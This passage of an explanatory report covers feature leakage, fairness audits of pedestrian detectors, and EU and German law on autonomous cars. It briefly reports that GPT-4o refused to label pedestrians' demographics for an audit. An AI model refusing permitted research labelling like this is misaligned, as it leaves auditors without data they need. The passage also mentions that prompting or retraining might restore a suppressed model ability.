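Nobody would mind if a car could work out which of these ten classes a pedestrian belongs to. The classes were chosen only to make the observer's starting guess as poor as possible, so that the feature improves it the most. The theorem guarantees that some attribute leaks, and this one is enough to satisfy it, but it does not show that identity or age must leak. For example, if each pair of pictures contains one person from group A and one from group B, the feature reveals nothing about the group, yet its utility is still 0.85 bits.

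The attribute is also artificial because its classes depend on whether the person crossed as well as on the picture. The definition allows this. Issa and colleagues call the same choice in their own work conservative, and add that the narrower version appears considerably harder to analyse.

The four-picture example shows that the theorem would be false if it covered only attributes that depend on the picture alone and have no other link to the label. For any such attribute, an observer without the feature can guess the pair from the label, which works 90 per cent of the time, and then guess the attribute as if that pair were correct. This observer is right at least 90 per cent as often as one who has the feature. The gain from the feature is therefore at most log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits, far below the utility of 0.85.

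The table repeats the calculation for labels that are more or less predictable from the picture.

| Chance that the pair predicts the label | Utility (bits) | Worst-case gain (bits) | Guessing the worst-case attribute | Largest gain if the attribute depends only on the picture (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.26 | 1 | 20% → 40% | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 1 | 10% → 20% | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0.986 | 1 | 1% → 2% | 0.014 |
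| 99.9% | 0.999 | 1 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.001 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | No gain | 0 |

As the label becomes more predictable, the worst-case gain stays at 1 bit until the label is certain, then drops to zero. But the attribute that produces this gain becomes harder to guess, and the observer almost never guesses it correctly, even with the label. Measuring the gain as a ratio makes sense for secrets such as passwords, which are already hard to guess. For a pedestrian's sex or ethnicity, the change in percentage points is usually more informative.

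When the label is hard to predict, even attributes that depend only on the picture can leak more than the utility, as in the top row. Real attributes can also be linked to the label in ways the picture doesn't show. If a blurred image could show either a child or an adult, and children step out more often, then age and crossing are related even among identical images. So the narrower calculation doesn't rule out such a leak for age, or for any other particular attribute.

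### Twelve face attributes

Whether ordinary attributes leak therefore has to be tested by experiment. Stadler and colleagues used LFWA+, a set of 13,143 face photographs with yes-or-no labels, and chose 12 labels subjective enough to fit the theorem's assumption. They trained a small image network on each label in turn and tested what its last layer revealed about the other labels. One simulated observer saw only the correct task label. A second also saw the features and trained a standard classifier on a fifth of the photographs, set aside for this purpose.

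The label alone sometimes revealed another attribute. "Attractive" and "male" had a correlation of −0.31, which helped the label-only observer guess a person's sex. A user who agreed to have their attractiveness rated might not expect this. Stadler and colleagues think no provider could list every attribute that a task's output reveals, and suggest that providers at least test the most sensitive ones and tell users the results.

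For each of the 12 tasks, the observer's gain on at least one other attribute exceeded the features' utility for the task itself. Features trained to detect smiling helped identify people labelled "white", and features trained to detect oval faces revealed a good deal about a person's sex. These are natural attributes, so the result goes beyond what the theorem guarantees.

Stadler and colleagues then used an adversarial method to censor the attribute that leaked most in each network. Leakage of that attribute fell, so an auditor who checked only that attribute would have recorded an improvement. But leakage of another attribute rose, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. In every case they could still find an attribute with a gain above the task's utility.

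The pattern also appeared in earlier layers, in a larger image network and in a network trained on Texas hospital records. After a different kind of censoring, the gain on census data exceeded the utility for two of four sensitive attributes.

Comparing gain with utility can be misleading, however. If 90 per cent of people share an attribute, a feature can improve guesses of it by at most 0.15 bits, whereas an evenly split attribute leaves room for a full bit. A task with a lopsided label therefore has low utility even when the network does it perfectly, and the gain on some evenly split attribute can easily exceed it. The image network also passed on 256 numbers for a yes-or-no question. The experiments show that ordinary features leak natural attributes and that censoring those attributes one at a time doesn't fix this, but not that a much narrower feature, like the one in the four-picture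 example, would leak them too.

### Labels that the picture settles

If the picture fully determines the label, the theorem does not apply. Stadler and colleagues show that the perception module can then pass on only the label, which gives full utility and no leakage beyond the label (bottom row of the table).

Sensor data nearly settles some of what a controller needs to know. A good lidar scan, for example, largely determines where a pedestrian is and completely rules out most other positions. The object list passes on roughly labels of this kind and little else. But no picture settles what the pedestrian intends to do, and intention is what designers most want rich features for.

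A designer could also define the label as the correct action, such as "stop", and have the perception module pass on only that. The module would then make the decision itself, using the whole image. This restriction limits what anyone reading the message can learn, but the module can still treat pedestrians differently by ethnicity.

### Protecting named attributes

Another way around the theorem is to protect only the attributes that matter, chosen in advance, instead of every attribute. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (Zhong, Assaad and Sreekumar, 2026) studies features that must be completely independent of one sensitive attribute. Roughly, such features can be useful if some change in the mix of pictures would alter the odds of the task label without altering the odds of the attribute. *Statistic Maximal Leakage* (2024), which measures leakage about a secret chosen in advance,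 also reports useful outputs that leak nothing about that secret.

The loss of accuracy depends on how closely the attribute and the task are related. In the earlier example, 80 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B are about to cross. A message that is independent of the group must be "about to cross" equally often for both. The best such message is right for about 70 per cent of people, compared with 100 per cent for an unrestricted message and 50 per cent for guessing.

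The designer can choose how to distribute the errors. If the perception module reports half of each group as about to cross, it misses 37.5 per cent of the people in group A who really are. If it reports 80 per cent of each group, it can include everyone who is about to cross, but it raises a false alarm for three quarters of the people in group B who aren't. A car's designers would have to choose the false alarms over the misses. In both cases, the module has to recognise the group in order to hide it.

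Experiments on faces fit this account. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (2025) found that hiding private attributes in CelebA photographs considerably reduced accuracy on attributes that correlate strongly with them, but had little effect on others, such as gestures. *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* (2024) proves a trade-off between usefulness and privacy for a single fixed attribute. *Only Whats Necessary* (2026) measures the trade-off for surveillance video by scoring each way of reducing the video on how well one model still detects unusual events and how well another can infer private information. A car company could score each version of its interface the same way if it first decided which attributes to test for.

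As a compromise, Stadler and colleagues suggest protecting every attribute that an observer could identify with reasonable effort. This might exclude contrived classes like those in the four-picture example without requiring anyone to write a list. They note that it would need different mathematics and would fall short of the original promise to reveal "nothing else".

### Comparison with differential privacy

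Some researchers had hoped that least privilege would be a cheaper alternative to differential privacy, which protects people by adding calibrated noise. The relevant version here is local differential privacy. It requires that for any two pictures *x* and *x′* and any message *z*,

*P*(*z*|*x*) / *P*(*z*|*x′*) ≤ 2<sup>*ε*</sup>

When *ε* is 1, a message can be at most twice as likely for one picture as for another. Stadler and colleagues prove that features meeting this condition also satisfy least privilege with *γ* equal to *ε*. Utility can't exceed *ε* under the first condition or *γ* under the second, and they conclude that least privilege offers no better trade-off.

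The two standards share an upper limit on utility, but least privilege lets the designer get much closer to it. In the four-picture example, the feature satisfies least privilege at 1 bit and has a utility of 0.85 bits. It doesn't satisfy local differential privacy at any setting, because one pair of pictures never produces the other pair's message. To satisfy it at 1 bit, the perception module would have to report the wrong pair a third of the time. The label could then be predicted with 63 per cent accuracy, and the utility would be 0.34 bits.

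Least privilege allows more useful features than local differential privacy because its guarantee is weaker. It limits how well an observer guesses on average, while local differential privacy limits what any single message can reveal, however rare the message is. Issa and colleagues recommend the stricter standard where even a small risk is unacceptable, as in databases of personal records.

At a crossing, the stricter standard would be dangerous. With *ε* at 1, one message could correctly distinguish an occupied crossing from an empty one at most two thirds of the time, if both were equally common. Being right 99.9 per cent of the time would require an *ε* of about 10, which gives very little protection because some messages could then be 1,000 times as likely for one person as for another.

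### When the recipient is a controller

Unlike an observer, which does harm by learning something, a controller does harm only through its actions. In the four-picture example, a controller that receives only the pair can respond to nothing else. It may treat leaning people differently from people who stand back, as its designers intended. The ten classes give it no further way to do harm, although they count as a full bit of leakage.

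For a real attribute, the useful measure is how much the distribution of messages differs between groups. Suppose the message is "leaning" for 60 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B. A controller with no other input can't stop for the two groups at rates more than 10 percentage points apart, however it was trained. Designers can calculate this limit without knowing anything about the controller. For a detailed embedding, though, the distributions may hardly overlap, so the limit is close to 100 points and of no use.

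Maximal leakage also limits what a controller can achieve. Issa and colleagues prove that if a recipient's reward is never negative, features with a maximal leakage of *ℓ* bits can multiply its best average reward by at most 2<sup>*ℓ*</sup>. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, extend the limit to observers whose reward depends in other ways on the probability they assigned to the right answer. The same limit applies to rewards for driving well, so a designer who made it tight enough to rule out any benefit from using ethnicity would also make the features nearly useless for driving.

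Fundamental leakage is a bigger problem with a controller than with the online service. The service can't give a correct answer without it, but for a controller trained on a biased driver's actions, it includes the driver's bias, which TC-LEACE preserves for the same reason. In the proxy example, an observer who knew only the driver's actions could guess a pedestrian's group correctly 60 per cent of the time. Features that met the standard perfectly could therefore pass on all of that bias.

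The theorem assumes an observer who makes the best possible use of the features. A company can't prevent a stranger from doing that, but it can limit what its own controller computes. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis et al., 2026) proposes something similar for language models, and cites the theorem as a limit on what such restrictions can achieve. The paper defines privilege as the set of computations a model can carry out, instead of the information it receives. Its method replaces each of a network's large tables of weights with the product of two thinner ones, and a setting determines how much of each the model can use. In one small model, some settings lowered scores in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology, while largely preserving them in other subjects.

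A driving planner restricted in this way would still receive features that encode ethnicity, but it might be unable to extract that information. Rauba and colleagues tested only language models and warn that clever prompting or further training might restore a suppressed ability. Further training is the greater worry for cars, because companies regularly retrain their planners.

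## What pedestrian-detection studies show about systems without demographic inputs

Restricting a planner's inputs can stop it from treating people differently based on information about them. But people can also fare differently because the perception module detects some of them less reliably. Studies of pedestrian detectors measure this difference in detection. A detector takes a camera image and draws a box around each person it finds. It learns from boxes labelled "person", with no mention of age, sex or skin tone.

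Withholding demographic labels from a detector is a weaker restriction than removing demographic information from its input, because the pixels still show people's height and skin colour. The studies therefore test a common hope that a system will treat groups equally if it isn't told which group anyone belongs to.

### Skin tone

Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, tested eight versions of two standard detectors on BDD100K, a collection of street images from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. They classified 387 pedestrians as having lighter skin and 100 as having darker skin, using the Fitzpatrick scale, which describes how easily skin burns.

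The gap in detection scores between lighter- and darker-skinned people depends on how closely a detector's box has to match the true one. The usual measure of overlap divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. Wilson and colleagues scored the detectors by average precision, which rewards finding people and penalises false alarms. When a box needed an overlap of at least 0.5 to count as correct, the detectors averaged 92.0 out of 100 for lighter-skinned people and 91.4 for darker-skinned people. When it needed at least 0.75, the scores were 67.1 and 55.9.

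The detectors found both groups about equally well, but drew less accurate boxes around people with darker skin. A box of the right size fails the strict test if it is off to one side by more than a seventh of its width, or about 7 centimetres for a person half a metre wide. An error like that would seldom matter for driving, but errors in height could matter more. The loose test accepts a box half as tall as the person, and a car that estimated distance from the box's height would place that person twice as far away as they are.

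The sample is small. Wilson and colleagues estimate that a score for the darker-skinned group could be off by as much as 17 points, and that confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned pedestrians. All eight detectors showed the gap at the strict setting, but they were all tested on the same 100 people.

Differences in labeling may also contribute to the gap. The eight detectors were trained on a general collection of photographs whose "person" boxes usually leave out umbrellas and suitcases, while the boxes in BDD100K often include them. When Wilson and colleagues trained one of the detectors on BDD100K, its gap at the strict setting fell from 9.5 points to 6.3.

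### Children

The evidence on age is stronger, and it concerns people whom detectors miss. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, added age and gender labels to a standard set of photographs and used published results for 33 detection methods. Of these, 27 missed a larger share of children than of adults, including all of the 24 best. Among those 24, the average gap was about 7 percentage points, and the miss rate for children was 1.4 times that for adults. (The paper gives the gap as "0.07 percentage points", but its miss rates are proportions.) The miss rate for women was about one percentage point higher than for men, a difference that could be due to chance.

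Only 7 per cent of the 589 people in these photographs, about 41, were children. A gap of 7 points therefore represents about three children, and a few difficult photographs could worsen all 33 methods' results for children. Most of the methods also predate deep learning, and the street photographs were not taken from a car.

Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test in *Unveiling the Blind Spots*, using 8,311 images from four driving datasets. Two annotators labelled the age of 20,115 pedestrians, of whom 591 were children. The researchers included only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or nothing in front of them. They tested eight detectors, four of which were general ones that also find cars and other objects and four of which were specialised for pedestrians.

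| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| ALFNet (pedestrians) | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 |
| CSP (pedestrians) | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 |
| MGAN (pedestrians) | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 |
| PRNet (pedestrians) | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 |
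| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 20.1 |

The detectors' average miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults. With 591 children, chance could shift a detector's miss rate for children by about 4 points either way, far too little to explain the gap. Children fared worse in all 32 comparisons across the eight detectors and four datasets, significantly so in 30.

The gap alone is a poor guide to choosing a detector. CSP has the smallest gap in the table, yet it missed about twice as many children as Faster R-CNN. Brandão noted that the best method in his study had one of the largest gaps but still found more children than the next best.

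### The skin-tone figure that changed

People still cite the first version of the study by Li and colleagues for finding that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned people. In the later version, detectors missed light-skinned people more often, by 0.44 points. The two versions' results for dry weather show where the difference came from. Each cell gives the miss rate for light-skinned people, then for dark-skinned people.

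| Detector | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 6.5%, 33.7% | 4.2%, 3.5% |
| RetinaNet | 8.8%, 33.2% | 6.6%, 3.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | 4.7%, 3.0% | 4.6%, 2.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.0%, 2.8% | 3.9%, 2.6% |
| ALFNet | 34.7%, 37.0% | 34.9%, 36.9% |
| CSP | 52.9%, 57.1% | 53.1%, 57.0% |
| MGAN | 44.5%, 47.9% | 44.7%, 47.8% |
| PRNet | 51.6%, 53.0% | 52.0%, 52.9% |
| Average | 26.1%, 33.4% | 25.5%, 25.9% |

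YOLOX and RetinaNet produced nearly all of the old gap, and the results for the other six detectors hardly changed. Li and colleagues used larger models of the general detectors for the later version. This probably explains part of the change, since YOLOX's miss rate for all adults in dry weather fell from 28.3 to 10.5 per cent. But its miss rate for dark-skinned people fell almost tenfold, while the rate for light-skinned people fell by only about a third. Either the smaller models had a severe weakness that the larger ones lack, or something went wrong in the first analysis. Rerunning the smaller models would show which explanation is right, and this matters to any company that uses a small detector to save computing power.

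The new figure also needs care, because it averages gaps in opposite directions. RetinaNet's miss rate over all conditions was 3.9 percentage points higher for light-skinned people, while CSP's was 3.4 points higher for dark-skinned people. The specialised detectors also missed 43 to 65 per cent of the people in this comparison, too many for use in a car, even though these people stood close to the camera.

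The old finding may persist partly because the introduction to the later version still lists skin tone among the attributes with "significant bias", shortly before it reports the small gap. Both versions use skin-tone labels that Wilson and colleagues collected, so neither is independent of the 2019 study.

### After dark

Detectors miss more people in every group at night. In the later version of the study, the average miss rate rose from 18.8 per cent by day to 37.7 per cent by night for adults, and from 41.3 to 63.2 per cent for children. Li and colleagues conclude that darkness worsens the bias against children, because the gap between children and adults widened from 22.45 to 25.48 percentage points.

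That conclusion is shaky. The percentages imply that the night images contained only 71 children, so the extra three points correspond to about two children. Measured as a ratio, the disparity shrank from 2.2 times the adult rate to 1.7 times. The detectors clearly missed most of the children at night, which is alarming whether or not the gap grew.

The change for women is better supported. The detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but at night their miss rate was on average 3.4 percentage points higher for women, a statistically significant difference for six of the eight detectors. Most of the night images come from a different collection than the day images, so something other than light, such as dark winter coats, might be responsible. Rain made little difference to any of the gaps, though the rainy images contained only about 20 children.

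Both studies found that detectors did better on darker-skinned people at night, contrary to what one might expect. In Li and colleagues' study, the detectors missed light-skinned people 3.2 points more often than darker-skinned people at night. Wilson and colleagues' night-time result is based on only 15 darker-skinned people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless cites Wilson and colleagues for 2.8 per cent lower precision on darker-skinned people in low light. That number matches the gap Wilson and colleagues reported for all hours combined.

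### Pose and hidden legs

Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied posture. They used 34,720 images from 31 European cities, in which earlier annotators had marked the joints of 194,909 pedestrians. Software used the joint positions to determine whether each person's legs were together or apart and whether an elbow was bent. The existing annotations also gave the direction each body faced. The study tested eight detectors, including versions of YOLOv12, a general detector from early 2025. These detectors are more current than those in the other studies, but still well behind the vision models of late 2026.

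A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the user discards boxes that score below a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.25, the detectors missed 22.5 per cent of people on average. They missed people with their legs together 6.8 percentage points more often than people with their legs apart, and people with straight elbows 4.9 points more often than people with a bent elbow. They missed people seen from the side 3.0 points more often than people seen from the front and 6.3 points more often than people seen from behind.

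These odds are bad for people waiting to cross. They usually stand with their legs together and face the road, so they are side-on to an approaching car.

Hidden joints made a bigger difference. The miss rate was about 21 points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, compared with 12 points for a joint in the arm or shoulder and 5 for an eye, ear or the nose. Parked cars hide the lower body, and they hide more of a child than of an adult, but this study had no age labels and could not test whether that affects detection.

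### Cars in service

All of these studies tested single images from one camera. Brandão points out that a real car sees the same pedestrian many times as it approaches and usually has lidar as well, so the gap in accidents will probably differ from the detection gap in the images. It could be much smaller. But repeated looks help less if the same child is hard to detect in every frame.

According to Gizmodo's *Cruise knew its robotaxis struggled to detect children* (2023), internal documents obtained by the news site The Intercept showed that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, knew its cars had trouble detecting children and kept operating the cars. Futurism adds that Cruise admitted to an error that made its cars lose track of children, which it says it fixed. Futurism also reports that a memo proposed running fewer cars during the day, when more children are outside. Cruise called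 it "inaccurate" to say that its cars did not detect children or take appropriate care around them. The documents are evidence that the problem can occur in cars on public roads, but they do not measure how large it was.

### Which causes the studies can separate

Size is the obvious explanation for the detection gap between adults and children. Suppose an object one metre tall spans 100 pixels in the image at a distance of ten metres, and a detector becomes reliable once a person is 60 pixels tall. It will detect a 1.75-metre adult from about 29 metres away, but a 1.20-metre child from only 20 metres. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers the difference in about two thirds of a second.

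Li and colleagues plotted bounding-box sizes and found that children and missed pedestrians both tend to have small boxes. This is consistent with children being missed because they look small, but the plots don't show whether detectors miss a child more often than an adult who looks equally small. Brandão tried to reduce the effect of size by including only people near the camera with little in front of them. The gap between children and adults remained, but a nearby child still looks smaller than a nearby adult. A better test would match each child with an adult of the same height in pixels. If the gap vanished, sharper cameras might be enough to fix it. Otherwise, the cause would lie in how children look or move, or in how few of them were in the training data.

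Children are rare in the data. Brandão notes that 18 per cent of the French population was under 15, yet children made up only 7 per cent of the people in his photographs, and they make up 3 per cent in the four driving datasets. Many children are in school when the recording cars go out. In Brandão's study, six methods trained on one mixture of data had an average gap of 10 points between children and adults, while two methods trained on an enlarged collection did better on children than on adults. This suggests that training data matter, but the groups are small and the methods differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show how much.

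For skin tone, Wilson and colleagues tested training data more directly. Their training set had about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned people as darker-skinned people, so errors on the larger group had more influence on the detector. To offset this, they gave errors on darker-skinned people three times the weight. The score at the strict setting rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. The gap shrank only from 6.3 points to 5.1, so the imbalance in influence explains little of the gap. They also ruled out crowding as the main cause, because the gap across the eight detectors grew from 11.2 points to 12.5 when they removed everyone who was partly hidden.

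The posture gaps are the least affected by how large people appear in the image. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues looked only at people taller than 110 pixels, every gap kept its direction and none changed by more than about 1.5 points. Rarity doesn't explain the gaps well either, since three quarters of the people in the images had straight elbows and the detectors still missed them more often than people with a bent elbow. Perhaps the detectors miss people with straight arms and legs together because they look more like posts.

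The effect of lighting is harder to separate from other factors, since night images also differ in place, clothing and the people who are out. Photographing the same people on the same street by day and by night would isolate it, and this would be easy to do in a simulator.

### Why hiding age from the planner changes nothing

Suppose a company removes all information about age from its planner's inputs, and the planner yields to every pedestrian the detector reports. If the detector is Faster R-CNN working from a single image, the car yields to 95 per cent of adults but only 74 per cent of children. The planner treats both groups the same, but the detector misses more of the children.

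The candidate causes all lie outside the planner. Deleting an age field doesn't change a child's size in the image, the number of children in the detector's training data, the street lighting or how people stand.

Giving the planner information about age would not close this gap either. The planner could leave extra room for detected children, but it can't yield to children the detector missed. It could equalise the two rates only by ignoring more than a fifth of the detected adults, which would help nobody. It can, however, drive more slowly wherever its view is poor or children are likely, such as outside a school. This gives the detector more time to detect everyone and requires no information about any individual.

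Some restrictions on what a detector passes to the planner can increase both misses and disparities. Designers often discard low-confidence boxes to produce a clean list of objects. For the largest YOLOv12 model, raising the confidence threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased the miss rate from 5.5 to 51.3 per cent, and the gap between people with their legs together and people with their legs apart grew from 4.6 to 15.7 points. Some filtering is necessary because a threshold of 0 would give the planner too many false alarms, but even a filter that uses no demographic information most often removes the people who are hardest to detect. Passing on uncertain boxes with their scores would let the planner slow down for a possible pedestrian.

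### Finding a gap takes labels

Researchers could not have found these gaps under a strict rule against recording attributes. The driving datasets had no age labels, so Li and colleagues added them by hand. A company that refuses to label pedestrians' ages can truthfully say that its system doesn't use age, but it won't know how many children the system misses.

Skin tone is also difficult to label in street images. When Wilson and colleagues began, even the same annotator gave different answers for the same small picture at different times. They therefore kept only boxes of at least 10,000 pixels. With the camera in the example above, an adult fills a box that size at roughly eleven metres. An audit with this cut-off doesn't measure detection of people further away, where a car at city speed still has room to brake.

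Brandão adds that a street dataset with recognisable ages and genders is a privacy problem, and that some countries may restrict photographing children. Restricting what the sensor records makes this conflict between privacy and checking for bias worse. If a camera records only 16 by 16 pixels, nobody can use the recordings to check whether the system failed some groups more than others. The company would need a separate test with an ordinary camera alongside.

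Software can do some of the labelling. Gannamaneni (2023), in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta Data Generation in AD Datasets*, examines whether CLIP can generate such descriptions for street and railway images. An auditor who used CLIP this way would depend on the same ability that makes its features worrying inside a car. A model may also refuse to label people, as GPT-4o did when asked for pedestrians' demographics in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*. If the labelling model has trouble recognising distant children, the audit will miss the failures it is meant to find.

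Correcting a gap may also require labels. Wilson and colleagues needed to know which training examples showed darker-skinned people before they could give those examples more weight. Other repairs don't need demographic labels. Li and colleagues suggest brightening dark images, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues trained a small YOLOv12 model further on pedestrian images. At a threshold of 0.75, this further training cut the gap for leg position from 12.6 to 6.8 points but widened the gap between side and back views from 7.7 to 11.5 points. Checking only leg position would have missed the wider gap, so engineers need labels to measure a repair's effects even when the repair itself doesn't use them.

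The dilemma is milder because demographic labels can be kept out of the planner. An auditor can keep a labelled test set that never goes into a car, and the weights in Wilson and colleagues' method affect only training, so the finished detector still outputs bounding boxes without demographic labels. A company can therefore restrict the controller's inputs and still collect information about the people its cars meet, though it then has to protect that information.

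The posture study used only the positions of people's joints and the direction they faced, not their age or sex, which suggests a way to audit with less personal data. A company could sort people by height, measured by lidar, and check whether its detector misses those under 1.4 metres more often. This would reveal most of any failure to detect young children without anyone guessing their ages. It would not work for skin tone, which has no harmless proxy.

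### Whether a planner needs to know who is a child

Cruise's safety documents support the view that a planner needs to know a pedestrian's age as well as position and speed. According to InsideEVs' *Cruise's Troubles Continue*, the documents treated children as a special category of pedestrian because children are unpredictable, and mentioned a need "to distinguish children from adults". Brandão also describes children as more varied walkers, who run, play and bend down to pick things up. A planner that models every pedestrian's movement on an adult's will leave a child too little room. The detector is also likely to stop detecting a child sooner than an adult, which is a second reason for caution. Many people also think a car should take more care around children anyway. On this view, withholding age for the sake of equal treatment would put children in danger.

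The case against passing on age is that most of these reasons are about size and movement. Small people are hard to see and people who dart about are dangerous, whatever their age. The object list already includes height and velocity, so a planner can learn to leave more room for anyone short or erratic. This would also protect a wheelchair user whose head is at a child's height. The vehicle would sometimes be needlessly cautious around a short adult, but the delay would be brief. A separate "child" label would introduce errors around the age of twelve. It would also make it easy to pick out children in the system's recordings, which somebody might later do for another purpose.

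A pedestrian's height reveals some information about age. This is acceptable because the planner should respond to the aspects of age that affect safety, so a designer wants a proxy that carries mainly that information. A proxy for ethnicity is a problem because the planner should not respond to ethnicity at all.

This solution is weakest for children who haven't moved yet. Motion gives no warning until a child starts to run, and height and speed alone don't distinguish a tall twelve-year-old standing at the kerb from an adult. The measured height may also be wrong when a parked car hides someone's legs. Adding pose and gaze might help in some of these cases, but it would widen the interface again and reveal other attributes.

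On balance, height and motion seem to be better initial inputs for the planner than age, with age labels kept for testing. The test would compare how much room the car leaves for tall children and for adults of the same height, in scenes where the children did something sudden. If the car comes too close to the children, the planner needs age as an input.

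## Privacy by design in law and in deployed cameras

When a company keeps age out of its planner but collects age labels for testing, both choices concern personal data, and European law regulates both. The law builds on privacy by design, the idea that engineers should build limits on personal data into a system from the start, because limits added later come after the data have been collected and copied. Ann Cavoukian, a Canadian privacy regulator, developed the idea in the 1990s, and it has been a legal duty in the EU since 2018.

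### What the GDPR asks of an embedding

The duty comes from *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the GDPR. (The GDPR uses "controller" for the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Here that organisation is "the company", and the controller is still the part of a car that chooses actions.)

EdLaw's *Principles relating to processing of personal data* reproduces Article 5, which contains two of the relevant rules. Purpose limitation allows a company to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and the company may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Data minimisation requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes. Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, requires a company to put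 these principles into practice through technical and organisational measures, both when it chooses its methods and when it processes the data. Its default settings must process only the data each purpose needs. Which measures are suitable depends on the state of the art, the cost and the risk to people.

This applies only if the embedding is personal data, meaning it relates to an identifiable person. A 2026 text from the Council of the European Union restates the test, which considers every means reasonably likely to be used to identify the person. The same embedding could therefore be personal data for one holder and not for another. A car company would find it hard to argue that its pedestrian embeddings fall outside the rule if it also stores the video, time and place. The Council's text is part of a set of proposed changes to the GDPR. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026),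 these changes still had to go through the EU's legislative process on 1 July 2026.

Purpose limitation is the easiest of the rules to apply to an embedding because it restricts what the company does with the embedding, so nobody has to know what information it contains. But a rule about use doesn't change the embedding itself, so features computed for driving remain just as easy to reuse for finding people. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) recommend technical barriers to reuse, such as encryption. Encryption can protect stored embeddings from thieves, but the planner has to receive them unencrypted.

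Data minimisation is harder to apply, because an engineer can justify each field in an object list but not each of 256 numbers without assigned meanings. The company could compare whole interfaces instead. Removing the embeddings of road users barely lowered the score in Waymo's MoST experiment, so a regulator might reasonably ask why those embeddings are necessary. The company might answer that they matter when a pedestrian hesitates at the kerb. A test on such pedestrians could settle the question, and the company is the party able to run it. The principle also requires data to be "adequate", so a blurred or low-resolution camera that left the car unable to see children would not satisfy it.

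Under Article 25, a company must also be able to show that its measures work. For an embedding, this would mean probing it for age, sex, ethnicity and identity with more than one kind of probe. The duty begins when engineers choose an encoder, but it falls on the company that processes the data. The GDPR only encourages the developer that trained the encoder to consider privacy, so the developer may have no duty under this article even though it knows the most about the training.

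The GDPR requires what is necessary and appropriate. A company can comply with that, though it may not know in advance whether a regulator will agree that it has. The law doesn't require that features reveal nothing beyond the task, which Stadler and colleagues proved is impossible for many useful features.

Stricter rules cover "special categories" of data, which include data that reveal ethnic origin, religion or health but do not include age or sex. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that data can belong to a special category even if they reveal such a fact only indirectly. Read literally, that ruling could cover almost any street photograph. EU regulators' guidance on video is narrower and depends on whether a company uses the footage to deduce the sensitive fact. Neither the ruling nor the guidance settles whether the stricter rules apply when a planner deduces such a fact internally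 without anyone intending it to.

### Germany's rule on what a car may do

Lawmakers can also restrict a system's behaviour without restricting the information it receives. The German transport minister's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules, the ninth of which prohibits "any distinction based on personal features" when an accident is unavoidable. Germany put a version of this rule into law in July 2021, in section 1e of its road traffic act, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909). The section requires an accident-avoidance system that provides for "keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale" (no further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics).

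The two texts differ more than summaries usually suggest.

| | Ethics commission, rule 9 | Road traffic act, section 1e |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | Unavoidable accidents | Unavoidable danger to one human life or another |
| Prohibited | Any distinction by personal features | Further weighting by personal characteristics |
| Features named | Age, gender, physical or mental constitution | None |
| Offsetting victims against one another | Prohibited, though programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable | No equivalent |
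| People who did not create the risk | Those who did must not sacrifice them | No equivalent |

Ethnicity and religion are missing from the commission's list. The law probably covers them, because the explanatory notes in the German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) introduce the same features with "etwa" ("for instance").

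Neither text forbids a car to detect anyone's age. In ordinary driving, German law may even require something close to it. Section 1e also requires autonomous cars to obey the traffic rules addressed to drivers. Section 3(2a) of the road traffic regulations requires drivers to slow down and be ready to brake around children, older people and people who need help, so that they come to no harm. A car could comply by recognising these people, or by treating everyone as if they might be one of them. If it recognises them, it must use age when deciding how carefully to approach, but disregard age if it cannot avoid hitting one of two people. Restricting the planner's inputs can't enforce that distinction, because the same planner would handle both situations.

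The rule also applies only where danger to human life is unavoidable. The drivers in Portland who kept Black pedestrians waiting longer created no such danger, so a car that copied them would not break this part of section 1e, although other equality law might apply.

It is also difficult to establish whether a learned planner complies. The manufacturer has to declare that the car meets section 1e before Germany's motor vehicle authority will approve it. The wording suits a program in which someone could find a line of code that assigns weights to people, but a trained network might favour some people over others without any such line. A tester could change only a pedestrian's apparent age in a simulated dilemma and compare the outcomes, as FairYield did with written scenes. Withholding age from the planner would be simpler evidence, though height would remain as a proxy for age.

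For now, sensors may be a tighter constraint than ethics. The commission wrote that no existing technology had all the information needed to reliably assess an accident's consequences. Eight years later, Fischer (2025), of the German Aerospace Center, wrote in slides that reliably telling people from objects was still possible only with great effort.

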